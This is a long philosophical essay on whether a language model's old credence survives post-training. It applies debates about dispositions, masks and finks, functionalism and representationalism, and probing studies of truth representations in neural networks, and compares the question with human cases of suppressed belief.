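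A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel, for whom belief depends only on facts near the surface, may prefer Manley and Wasserman's analysis, which doesn't mention K. On their analysis, an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. Packed glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the possible cases in which someone strikes it, most of which involve no packing. The Stanford entry objects that nobody has a clear way to measure proportions of infinitely many cases. In practice, an experimenter could sample many prompts. If the post-trained model denied p in response to nearly all of them, it would have lost the disposition to affirm p, whatever remained in its weights.

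Lewis's analysis deals with finks better than with masks. Packed glass keeps its structure when someone strikes it, but it doesn't break. Lewis suggests that how we describe such cases may be only a matter of "book-keeping". We can say that poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks the disposition, or we can write the exception into C and say that poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without an antidote. Lewis leans towards the second description. The Stanford entry points out that this fits badly with his treatment of the sorcerer. If packed glass is not disposed to break when someone strikes it, while an identical unpacked glass is, then two intrinsically identical things differ in their dispositions after all.

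For credences, the choice of C is substantive because it requires deciding which dispositions belong to the credence. For example, a model may be disposed to affirm p when asked in a setting with no pressure to deny it, but not when asked in an ordinary chat.

### Masks inside the object

The packing or sorcerer that keeps a fragile glass from breaking is outside the glass. Post-training, however, changes the model's own weights, so anything in the weights that conceals an old credence is an intrinsic mask. Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions can have intrinsic masks or finks.

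Choi thinks there cannot, and Handfield and Bird agree with him. Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass itself, so that any blow would make it lose its usual structure. Handfield and Bird say this glass is not fragile. They make the same point about masks with two men who drink milk. Joon's body does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his drink. He is still lactose intolerant, and the lactase he adds is a mask. Jim's body makes its own lactase, but nobody would say Jim is lactose intolerant with a built-in mask.

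Bird may have had second thoughts, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an unpublished manuscript of his among the criticisms of this view. In their joint paper, Handfield and Bird also consider Fara's argument that someone who gets stomach aches from lemons keeps that disposition while a glass of milk briefly protects him. They doubt that the milk is intrinsic to him, but say that if Fara is right, their claim needs only a small change. An object could then have a disposition along with a temporary intrinsic mask, but not along with a relatively permanent one.

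Choi imagines a triangle with an intrinsic property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle, even though nobody could count three corners. So on his view shape, unlike fragility, can coexist with an intrinsic fink. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield develops this into a general test for distinguishing dispositions from other properties. If they are right, the usual verdicts on post-training return, and a credence can survive under a permanent mask in the weights if it is a stored state, which is more like a shape, but not if it is a disposition.

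Clarke defends intrinsic finks with the case of a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Clarke still counts him as strong because he has the same muscles as before. Choi replies that the same reasoning would make aluminium disposed to rust, since it has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust and is protected only by the oxide skin it forms. It would also make healthy birds disposed to fall out of the sky, since they have weight and stay up only because they can fly.

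Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, tries to defend Clarke's conclusion without relying on the example of rusting aluminium. His example is Batfink, a robot with enough charge to kill anyone who touches it and a detachable device, the modulator, that disconnects the battery on contact. Ashwell had asked why such an object would need protective machinery if it weren't dangerous. Tugby adds that once the modulator is detached, the robot can certainly electrocute people, yet it has gained no new part or positive property. He argues that an absence cannot give a robot the power to kill, so it must have had the disposition all along.

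From this, Tugby concludes that an object has an intrinsically finkable disposition if it meets two conditions. It has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition, and the interfering part could be removed without any other positive change to the object. Aluminium does not meet these conditions, because anything that did not form the oxide would be a different substance. The flying bird does meet them, and Tugby accepts that it is in some sense disposed to fall, since it has to keep working to stay in the air.

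Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, looks for a compromise in two details of the dispositions, their circumstances and their strength. A metal rod can be disposed to break in a fall at 10 to 20 kelvin but not at room temperature, and it keeps the low-temperature disposition in a warm kitchen. Strength matters because a young football player might count as disposed to run the ball all the way if he would do so in 30% of relevant cases, and as disposed to drop it if he would do so in 20%. He can have both dispositions, and one can mask the other. But nothing can have two strong dispositions with incompatible effects in the same circumstances.

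Kittle's compromise rules out one kind of concealed credence in the example model. The model cannot be disposed to affirm p at a strength of 0.70 and to deny it at 0.95 in the same circumstances, since the two add up to 1.65. But it could affirm p at 0.70 when completing a newspaper article and at 0.05 in a chat.

If an object can have opposite dispositions, it also raises what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. In their example, Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and gets 456 instead of 466. Martin and Heil want to say that Saul still has the disposition to add correctly, and that something interferes with it. But if a poor memory is the cause, Saul is also disposed to answer 456, and they must explain why only the disposition to answer 466 counts as the rule he follows. Likewise, a model with a hidden disposition to affirm p is also disposed to deny it, so finding the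 hidden disposition does not show that it is the model's credence. A better reason to count it as the credence would be that the model's inferences, plans and bets still depend on it.

### A prompt, an adapter and new weights

A model with weights W might give "yes" a share of 0.70 when asked whether p, and a share of only 0.05 when the prompt starts with an instruction to deny p. "Masked" is the better description of this case, because the weights are the same and the old share returns in the next conversation without the instruction. Defenders and opponents of intrinsic masks can agree on this, since the instruction is outside the network. Choi would say that the network is still disposed to affirm p when asked without the instruction.

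They might disagree about a product that always includes the instruction. Handfield and Bird discuss a uranium pile with boron rods that drop into it and prevent a meltdown when radiation gets too high. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and release mechanism is not. By the same reasoning, the network keeps its disposition to affirm p, but the system made up of the network and its permanent instruction lacks it.

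A prompt can also change a credence for the length of a conversation. If the prompt contained convincing evidence against p instead of an instruction, the model might answer "no" just as often, but it would also refuse bets on p and stop relying on p in its plans. Removing the evidence would bring back the 0.70, just as removing the instruction did, so the return of the old answer does not show that the prompt had only masked the credence.

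The second case is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a network does. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, training leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two much thinner matrices, B and A. For an input v, the layer computes Wv + BAv instead of Wv. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Because W is unchanged, removing B and A restores the layer's original computation exactly.

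Suppose such an adapter has reduced the share of "yes" answers to 0.05. Tugby's conditions seem to hold, because the network contains W, which we would ordinarily think confers the disposition to affirm p, and the adapter can be removed without changing anything else. Tugby could therefore say that the adapter masks the disposition. Handfield and Bird would say that W alone has the disposition but the network with its adapter does not, at least if the adapter is permanent.

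However, an adapter that can be removed exactly does not necessarily mask the credence. A developer might have trained it on a large body of good evidence that p is false, which the model now uses in everything it does. Detaching the adapter would still restore W exactly, but it would be odd to say that the model had believed p to degree 0.70 all along and that its new knowledge was hiding this belief. Tugby could still say that an underlying disposition to affirm p remained, but there would be no good reason to call that disposition the model's credence. The credence is better described as masked if the adapter interferes only with the expression of p, and as replaced if the adapter changes the estimate on which the model acts.

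Developers often merge an adapter into the network, storing the single matrix W + BA. Apart from rounding, the merged model gives the same outputs as before, but it no longer stores W separately. Nobody can work out W from the sum alone, just as nobody can tell whether 12 came from 7 + 5 or 9 + 3. Someone who has kept a copy of B and A can recover W by subtracting their product, but a copy on another computer is not an intrinsic property of the model, so by Lewis's principle it makes no difference to the model's dispositions.

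The same is true after full fine-tuning, which may change every weight and gives a model with weights W + D. Anyone with both versions can calculate D and subtract it, so any post-training is reversible in this trivial sense. If D happens to equal BA, the new model is identical to the merged one, and it would be strange if their credences differed because of how the developers had arrived at the weights.

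For a full change of weights, "removed" is the better description unless there is evidence of a surviving basis. The evidence would have to show that something in the new weights still carries the old 0.70 and that some other part stops it from having its usual effects. For instance, an experimenter might find that switching off a few components brings back the old bets and inferences as well as the old answer, without giving the model any information about p. Tugby could then describe the old dispositions as masked. Choi would still say that the model had lost them, because the interference is intrinsic. Handfield and Bird would agree that they were lost, because the interference is also as permanent as anything else in the weights. Anyone who says that the credence persists has to reject the view that these dispositions are lost or adopt the representational criterion.

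### Having a credence and getting it back

Sometimes a little further training restores an old answer. This suggests that the credence was there all along, but the model may instead have kept only a readiness to form it again. In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about, such as a belief about the name of her first school. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief she doesn't yet have. Most people have never considered whether Napoleon owned a telephone. They would conclude at once that he didn't, but they may not have believed it beforehand.

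Suppose that 20 training examples, none of which mentions p, bring the post-trained model back from 0.05 to 0.70. They may have removed a mask, or they may have caused the model to form the credence again from related facts it had kept. In the second case, the model was like Martin's dead wire, which becomes live only when a conductor touches it. The speed of the recovery is evidence that post-training left something useful in the weights, but we can't tell from it whether that was the credence itself or only facts from which the model could form it again.

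The model's behaviour before the extra training is better evidence. If the model was already betting on p and drawing conclusions from p, it had at least part of the old credence. If every output fitted a credence of 0.05, the case that the model still had the old credence depends on finding a blocked basis for that credence and unblocking it without adding anything from which the model could work out p afresh.

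The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a Muscovite who kept quiet about Stalin's purges in 1937 would speak up if the political climate changed. The change would give him no new evidence about the purges, only a chance to say what he already thought. Suppose his neighbour has come to accept the official line, but remembers enough about the arrests to change her mind within a minute if someone pressed her. She might end up saying the same thing just as quickly, but until then she does not think the purges are wrong. A post-trained model that has kept the facts supporting p, but no longer relies on p for anything, is in the neighbour's position.

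## Credence as an internal state with a functional role

If post-training shifts every answer, bet and inference to fit a credence of 0.05, a dispositionalist who holds that the old credence of 0.70 survives must argue that something masks it. Under the representational criterion, one can instead look inside the network for the state that carried the 0.70. Even if that state is still there, whether the credence survives depends on how much of its functional role the state must keep to count as a credence.

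### Stored sentences and causal roles

Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, the best known, holds that the mind stores representations as sentences in an innate "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a robot whose memory contains a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O. When asked what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines it with others according to rules and produces an answer. The stored sentence is a belief only if the robot is also ready to use it in drawing conclusions and working out how to reach its goals, since a mind could store the same sentence as something it hopes or doubts.

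In 2018 Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended this view against dispositionalism. According to Schwitzgebel's summary in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), they argue that representations explain what dispositions only describe. On their account, retrieving a representation of beer in the fridge causes a thirsty person to go to the kitchen, and people can generally believe whatever they can say because speech and belief draw on the same stock of representations.

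Representationalists also point to effects of a representation's form. In a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s, people who had to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and more accurate than people who had to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though both groups were looking for the same cards. If the second group's representation of the task contained two negations, the extra processing would explain the difference. A dispositionalist can record that the groups had different dispositions but needs something besides those dispositions to explain why.

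Schwitzgebel accepts that something inside people explains their behaviour, but denies that the definition of belief should include it. The dispute matters for whether a credence persists. If a credence is a cause of behaviour, it could remain after the behaviour stops, because something else could be blocking its effects.

Functionalists say which causes and effects a state must have to be a belief. In the 1960s D. M. Armstrong characterised mental states as states apt to produce certain behaviour. David Lewis defined them by their typical causes and effects, including their effects on one another. Both identified the mental state with whatever physical state plays the role, which in people is a state of the brain. The Stanford entry compares a hard drive, which can be made of plastic or steel as long as it does the right things in a computer. It lists four causal relations that functionalists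 often treat as typical of a belief that p:

- Thinking about premises from which p follows tends to cause the belief.
- Perceiving that p, in good conditions, tends to cause it.
- Together with a desire, it tends to cause an intention to do what would satisfy the desire.
- In conditions that favour sincerity, it tends to cause the believer to assert p.

Suppose new evidence for p still strengthens a state inside the post-trained model, but the state no longer influences anything else, including the model's bets and answers. A dispositionalist would ignore this state because they count only effects. A functionalist who also counts causes can recognize that the state has kept part of its role, since it still responds to evidence.

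### How a network could store a degree of belief

Fodor's picture suits outright belief better than credence. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel says its strictest defenders hold that a representation is normally either present or absent, and never "23% present". On this view, a credence of 0.70 can't be 70% of a sentence, but it could be a complete representation of p held with a certain strength. In a neural network, that strength might be how far the activations lie along some direction when the model processes p.

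Alternatively, the model could represent the probability itself, with a state whose content is "p has a probability of 0.70". Hofweber and colleagues distinguish this from a credence, since being 99% confident that Paris is in France is different from believing there is a 99% chance that it is. For example, someone who has peeked at a tossed coin and seen heads may be certain that it landed heads while still believing that the toss had a 50% chance of landing that way. Likewise, a post-trained model could retain "p has a probability of 0.70" as a remembered statistic while having a credence of 0.05 in p.

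The 0.70 might also have no location of its own. Thousands of weights could contribute to it, while also contributing to the model's confidence in many other propositions. Post-training could then change some of these contributions and not others, and it might be unclear whether the state still existed.

All three possibilities must allow for the difference between weights and activations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief is occurrent when it is at the front of someone's mind and standing when it is not. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) suggests that a language model's standing representations would be in its weights, and its occurrent ones in the activations that a prompt produces. Activations last only as long as the computation they belong to, so none survive post-training. A retained state must be something in the weights that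 makes the model produce an activation carrying the same information whenever p comes up.

Whatever plays the functional role of a belief that p need not be a stored representation of p. In Schwitzgebel's example, Cynthia believes there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She would also agree that there are fewer than 100 beers in the fridge, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and her brain can't have a separate representation for each. Representationalists reply that the mind stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest, which they call tacit. Schwitzgebel objects that this counts too many things as beliefs. If you know a number is divisible by 3 only when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, you can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but you probably didn't believe it until you did the sum.

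The example model may likewise have worked out its 0.70 from related facts each time someone asked. If so, those facts and the model's way of combining them are what could survive post-training. Representationalists regard whether a belief is stored or derived as an empirical question, because people should retrieve a stored belief faster than they infer one. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate such differences in speed from the time it takes to understand the question. In neural networks, Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, which suggests that a model may assess the parts of a sentence before the whole.

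### Vehicle, content and role

Philosophers call the physical thing that carries a representation its vehicle. A functionalist has no reason to say that a credence must keep exactly the same vehicle to persist, since one vehicle can take over another's role. That requirement would also mean that almost any full fine-tuning ends all the model's credences, even training that only teaches it to use shorter paragraphs, and few people would accept this. Keeping the same vehicle is also not sufficient for a credence to persist. If training reversed the way the rest of the network responds to a direction, positions along it that used to mean "probably true" might come to mean "probably false".

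Keeping the content and strength is closer to what the criterion requires. Suppose a position s along some direction encodes the model's confidence in p as log odds, and s is 0.85 in the base model. Suppose also that the log odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" are α + βs. This has the form of Smolin and Wilder's equation, except that an experimenter can read s from the activations instead of inferring it from the outputs. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives the base model's share of "yes" answers, 0.70. The table shows three ways post-training could lower that share to 0.05, and what would happen if new evidence then raised s by 2.

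| What post-training changes | s | α | β | Share of "yes" | Share after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | −2.94 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| The threshold for saying "yes" | 0.85 | −3.79 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| The link between state and answer | 0.85 | −2.94 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the state changes, the old credence is gone. If only the threshold moves, the state keeps its content and strength and still influences the answer, but the model needs much more confidence before it says "yes". The direct answers are the same in both cases, before and after the new evidence, so only the activations or other kinds of output can distinguish the two.

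When β falls to 0, the state also keeps its content and strength, but the model's answer no longer depends on it. Something like this may happen in real models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy, and that in later layers this information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. A model can therefore have the information needed for a correct answer and still answer incorrectly. Whether it believes the correct answer depends on what effects that information has inside the model before it answers.

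### How much of the role a credence needs

The strictest reply is that a credence needs its full role, including the tendency to cause assertions. The post-trained model does not assert p even when nothing discourages sincerity, so on this reply its credence of 0.70 is gone. One objection is that people who have just become paralysed keep their beliefs although they can't act on them. A defender of the full role can answer that beliefs only have to produce intentions, and a paralysed person's beliefs still do, even though those intentions no longer move their muscles.

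The distinction between paralysis and a change of mind is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has identified a stage of its computation at which an intention to say "yes" is complete and only saying it remains. Something that blocks the "yes" in the last layer might be like paralysis, while something that blocks it halfway through might be like a change of mind.

A more lenient reply is that a core role in inference is enough. This is attractive because beliefs, unlike hopes or imaginings, generally combine with a person's other beliefs to yield new ones. Suppose the model takes q to be 90% likely if p is true and 20% likely if p is false. If it reasons with a credence of 0.70 in p, its credence in q should be 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69. With a credence of 0.05 in p, it should be about 0.24. If an experimenter asked about q without mentioning p, an answer near 0.69 would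 suggest that the model was still using the old credence, provided that post-training hadn't changed its view of how p and q are related.

Functionalists disagree about whether inference is the core of a belief's role. According to the Stanford entry, Brian Loar put more weight on perception and on the link from belief and desire to intention. A state that affects the model's conclusions but none of its choices would keep its core role on the inferential view but lose much of that role on Loar's.

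Lewis's 1980 paper *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* gives the most lenient reply. Lewis imagines a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to be rid of it. Lewis thinks the man could still be in pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in human beings generally. On this view, a state's typical role in the relevant population matters more than its role in one individual.

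By analogy, a post-trained model would still have its credence of 0.70 if it were in the state that normally plays the role of that credence in models of its kind, even if the state had no effects in the post-trained model. The table applies the three replies to the example, assuming that the state keeps its content and strength.

| What the state still affects | Full role required | Core role in inference | Normal role in its kind |
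|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences and choices, but not direct answers | Gone | Persists | Persists if the base model sets the norm |
| Inferences only | Gone | Persists | Persists if the base model sets the norm |
| Nothing | Gone | Gone | Persists if the base model sets the norm |

The condition in the last column is serious. Lewis favours a population that includes us, includes the individual in question, does not make that individual exceptional, and forms a natural kind such as a species. A chatbot belongs with its base model by descent, but it also belongs with other chatbots, and a company may run very many copies of the post-trained model and hardly any of the base model. If the relevant population is chatbots of this sort, a state that has no effects in any of them does not play the role of a credence.

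Models may also differ too much to form a single population. Lewis could suppose that human beings have broadly similar brains, but separately trained base models may represent p by quite different patterns of activation. The relevant population may therefore consist of one base model and the models derived from it, and it means little to call a state typical of such a small group.

It may be better to look for the norm within a single network. Suppose that the same direction carries the model's confidence in thousands of propositions, and that it still drives answers, inferences and choices for nearly all of them. The state for p would then be an exceptional member of a kind that works normally, much as the madman is an exceptional human being. This version supports saying that the credence persists when post-training blocks the direction's effects for a few propositions, but not when it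 changes how the network uses the direction in general. It also fits the Stanford entry's suggestion that "typically caused" might refer to what caused such states in the young organism, since the base model is a natural counterpart to that organism.

I would not be surprised by a state with no effects that still carried information.

There is no particular reason to expect post-training to erase information that doesn't lower the model's reward. But if we call a state that carries this information a credence because of what similar states do elsewhere, we are treating it as a belief that the model never uses.

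### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the idea of a functional role into testable conditions. They recommend looking inside models because the usual ways of eliciting credences from humans work badly on models. Under one common payment rule, someone who states a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, so she maximises her expected payment by stating her real credence. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason has weakened because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, coding agents now carry out long plans. Looking inside models still has the advantage that researchers can inspect and alter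 every activation.

Their four conditions come in degrees:

- **Accuracy:** on questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers decode from the representation is mostly right.
- **Coherence:** the decoded credences roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to compound sentences and stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
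- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it computes its output.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence because, in any usable set of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence is also weak evidence, since a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same tests. Use comes closest to the functionalist's idea of a role, and researchers can test it by intervening. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation.

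In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions across domains, which is more encouraging than Marks and Tegmark's earlier finding that the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Results were especially good for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as minimal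 functionalism.

This is good evidence that some models have states with much of the functional role of belief. It bears less directly on whether a particular credence persists, because the conditions apply to a whole scheme of representation. A post-trained model could satisfy them across thousands of statements even if its state for p no longer affected anything. To show that the old 0.70 still has a role, an experimenter would have to alter the state for p and see whether the model's inferences or choices about p changed.

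The conditions also do not connect a model's beliefs before training with its beliefs afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein expect models that undergo only some fine-tuning to be fairly stable, but they hesitate to make stability across changing weights a condition of belief. A model could therefore meet all four conditions with a credence of 0.70 in p before post-training, and meet them again with a credence of 0.05 afterwards.

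### Whether a base model's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues think that a base model generally lacks beliefs even if it has accurate representations that guide its output. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state without that standard is some other kind of representation. A man who falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has a defective belief, even if it makes him a more confident cook. If he only imagines it, his imagining isn't defective just because it is false.

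Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard for a base model's internal states is how well they help it match its training text. The model may build a picture of the world to predict text better, and the picture may be true, but a simpler, false picture that predicted the text equally well would fully meet this standard. Post-training can change the standard. When raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and these states can thereby become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it from the start on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect.

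If they are right, the model's credence in p, if any, depends on why post-training lowered the share of "yes" answers to 0.05. If raters rewarded true answers, 0.05 may be the model's first credence in p. If the only reward came from a company that wanted its product to deny p, neither 0.70 nor 0.05 would be a credence. Post-training usually mixes aims. General training for truthfulness might turn the inherited state for p into a credence of 0.70, while a separate reward taught the model to deny p, so that its answers didn't reflect that credence.

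Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system which only predicts text can't know anything, because a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped their ancestors survive. This doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues directly, since they allow that a base model may represent the world accurately as a means to predicting text, and deny only that its representations are defective when false.

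The comparison with evolution does damage Hofweber and colleagues' argument in another way. If a state's standard comes only from the ultimate target of the process that produced it, the standard for human beliefs is reproductive success, and a false belief that helped people have children would fully meet it. Hofweber and colleagues would have to say either that people lack beliefs or that truth can become a state's standard when the state tracks the truth as a means to something else. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the second option for language models. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and on one prominent theory these states represent such objects because tracking them helped toads catch flies. Similarly, training to predict text can select for states that track the world. Hofweber and colleagues' own appeal to cameras depends on perception having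 the function of being accurate, and human perception acquired any such function through natural selection.

Another objection concerns training history. Suppose two companies arrived at the same weights, one by rewarding truth and the other by rewarding whatever pleased its customers. The two models would answer, infer and choose alike in every situation, but on Hofweber and colleagues' view, perhaps only one would have beliefs. The Stanford entry explains that functionalists usually define a mental state by its present causal role, whereas theories based on proper function look to evolution or learning. Someone who accepts the functionalist version of the representational criterion can therefore reject the argument about base models.

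Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out that RLHF may connect a model's states to human raters' opinions instead of the truth, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If those opinions are a good enough link to truth, it is harder to dismiss the link that a base model gets from encyclopedias and textbooks. The argument is a reason to check what a base model's probabilities are about, but it does not show that pre-training can't produce credences.

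### Memory traces and liberal representations

Schwitzgebel replies to representationalists that "representation is not belief". In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, he makes this point with the example of a man who says that men and women are intellectually equal but is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent comment. Schwitzgebel allows that the man might have contradictory representations, but thinks that what the man believes depends on how he acts and reacts. Gradual forgetting raises a similar difficulty. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université describe a student who forgets, over several decades, that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a certain passage. A representationalist can say that the representation is intact and only her access to it has declined. Schwitzgebel answers that unless people never lose representations, hers must vanish at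 some moment, and it is hard to say when. And if she sincerely says that she doesn't know and can hardly ever recall it, a surviving trace is a poor reason to say that she still believes it.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf makes a similar distinction in a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. He suggests that a memory is just an accessible trace of information, and that a belief requires more. This distinction counts strongly against treating a state of the post-trained model as a credence merely because a probe can detect it. It is a much weaker objection when the model still uses the state to reach conclusions about q, since the student's trace has no such effects. Representationalists can also reply that access comes in degrees. A state may be available to some processes and not to others, and an experimenter can find out which.

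Schwitzgebel's June 2022 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, presents representationalists with a dilemma about what it takes to store a representation. On a liberal view, a mind stores "there's beer in the fridge" whenever it has the dispositions typical of someone who believes it. Representationalism then differs from dispositionalism only in its misleading way of talking. A stricter view requires the mind to work in a particular way inside, which makes the theory more likely to be wrong about how minds work and, Schwitzgebel thinks, less relevant to what people care about when they ask what someone believes.

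Because of this dilemma, liberal representationalism can't say that a credence survives post-training once the dispositions have changed, since it has no stored state apart from the dispositions. To defend that claim, one must specify an internal state, such as a position along a particular direction, and show that the state for p still encodes a credence of 0.70. For people, such a claim is mostly speculation. For a neural network, researchers can test it by reading and changing the activations, so the empirical risk is easier to accept. The objection about relevance remains. If the model's every use of p fits a credence of 0.05, Schwitzgebel can grant that the state exists and still ask why anyone should call it what the model believes.

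## Human cases of suppressed, concealed and overlaid belief

The idea that a model might keep a credence it no longer expresses gets much of its appeal from human cases. People hide their opinions, deny them under threat, and still feel drawn to ideas they gave up years ago. In most of these cases, however, the hidden state still has many effects, so a dispositionalist can recognise it as easily as a representationalist can.

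### Pain without pain behaviour

Hilary Putnam's 1965 paper *Brains and Behavior* argues against logical behaviourism, which analyses mental states entirely as dispositions to behave. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", adults who can suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They never wince, sob or clench their fists, though they may mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. He then imagined the X-world, where people have stopped even talking about pain. Someone there may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, but he keeps quiet because screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concluded that if the X-world is possible, the fact that someone is in pain implies nothing about how he will behave, or even how he will probably behave.

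The case concerns pain and does not carry over easily to belief. A pain seems to consist mostly of how it feels, so someone can have all of it while sitting perfectly still. It is hard to say that believing Napoleon died on St Helena also consists mostly of how it feels.

Schwitzgebel, who holds a dispositional view of belief but not of pain, thinks that Putnam's argument fails even for pain. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), he imagines a planet with one small patch of water, which the inhabitants are determined to keep pure. Their machines wrap a sugar cube in a membrane as soon as it gets wet, or knock each escaping molecule back into place. Sugar never dissolves there, but nobody would conclude that solubility isn't a disposition. Dispositions show themselves only when nothing interferes, and the X-worlders' fear of disgrace interferes with their disposition to show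 pain. The X-worlders also have private thoughts about the pain, which Schwitzgebel counts among the relevant dispositions.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could tell interference from a genuine counterexample. Schwitzgebel answered that it depends on which exceptions it is useful to set aside, not on how common they are. This is easy enough to accept for sugar, since we know how sugar behaves in other conditions, but much harder to accept for a post-trained model that denies p in response to every prompt, because it gives no other responses to compare with those denials.

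McGinn, in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, turns the same kind of argument against functionalists. He argues that just as a paralysed person can be in pain without moving, a "mentally paralysed" person could be in pain without the pain having any of its usual effects on other mental states. If so, a mental state's inner effects cannot define it any more than its outer effects can. This is plausible for pain because the feeling would remain. But it is unclear what would remain of a belief that led to no inference, surprise or conscious thought, apart from stored information.

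The analogy with a trained model is also weak because Putnam's readers know by stipulation that the X-worlders are in pain, and nobody can stipulate that the model in the running example still holds p at 0.70.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, from his book *Mental Reality* (1994), are intelligent beings rooted to the ground, who observe the local weather and have thoughts, hopes and feelings about it. They cannot behave in any way and have no dispositions to do so. According to Roughley's *Wanting and Affect*, Strawson uses them mainly to challenge the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act. Roughley argues that even without pleasure or displeasure, the Watchers could want sunshine by setting a standard and noting whether the weather met it. But they could not want anything without the capacity to believe, because wanting something to be the case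 requires a conception of things being the case.

Dispositionalists have a good reason to count private reactions. Suppose a Watcher's credence that it will rain by evening is 0.70. If only dispositions to speak, bet and choose counted, she would have no credence, and a fall to 0.05 would change nothing, which seems wrong. She is disposed to be surprised by a dry evening and to infer from rain that the ground will be soft, so on Schwitzgebel's broader account she has much of the pattern of dispositions that makes up belief. The representational criterion gives a similar result if a state inside her responds to clouds and contributes to her inferences, although a functionalist who requires beliefs to produce intentions would say that part of belief's functional role is missing.

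A defender of the narrow view might say that the Watcher would fetch an umbrella if she had arms and legs. Strawson blocks this reply by ruling that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent, and Milligan (2007) endorses this rule in *Whimsical Desires*. Without it, a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first assembled it into Milligan. Milligan thinks a further limit is necessary, but he doesn't want to exclude every change in the agent, since he himself has to change before he applauds, by coming to believe that the opera is over.

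Prompting a model and retraining it differ in a similar way. A prompt changes the activations and so can reveal what the model is already disposed to do. Training the model until it affirms p is closer to assembling the chemicals, because it can create a disposition the model didn't have.

Humans could in principle be in a condition like that of the Watchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act.

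The Weather Watchers still have experiences, which a language model may never have had. Strawson, in *‘Mental’*, a chapter of the same book, defines a mental being as one that has experiences, and holds that only such a being can have mental properties. He therefore excludes machines that sort circles from squares without experiencing anything. He says he is setting out an intuition, not giving an argument. Anyone who accepts the intuition must first show that a model has experiences before using the Weather Watchers to support the claim that it has a hidden credence. Without the intuition, the case for a hidden credence has to rest on the functional role of some state in the network, and the story adds little to it.

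### Concealed opinions and forced recantation

Real concealment usually leaves more evidence. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He also discusses people who misrepresent what they believe. Life under communism in Eastern Europe is one of his main examples.

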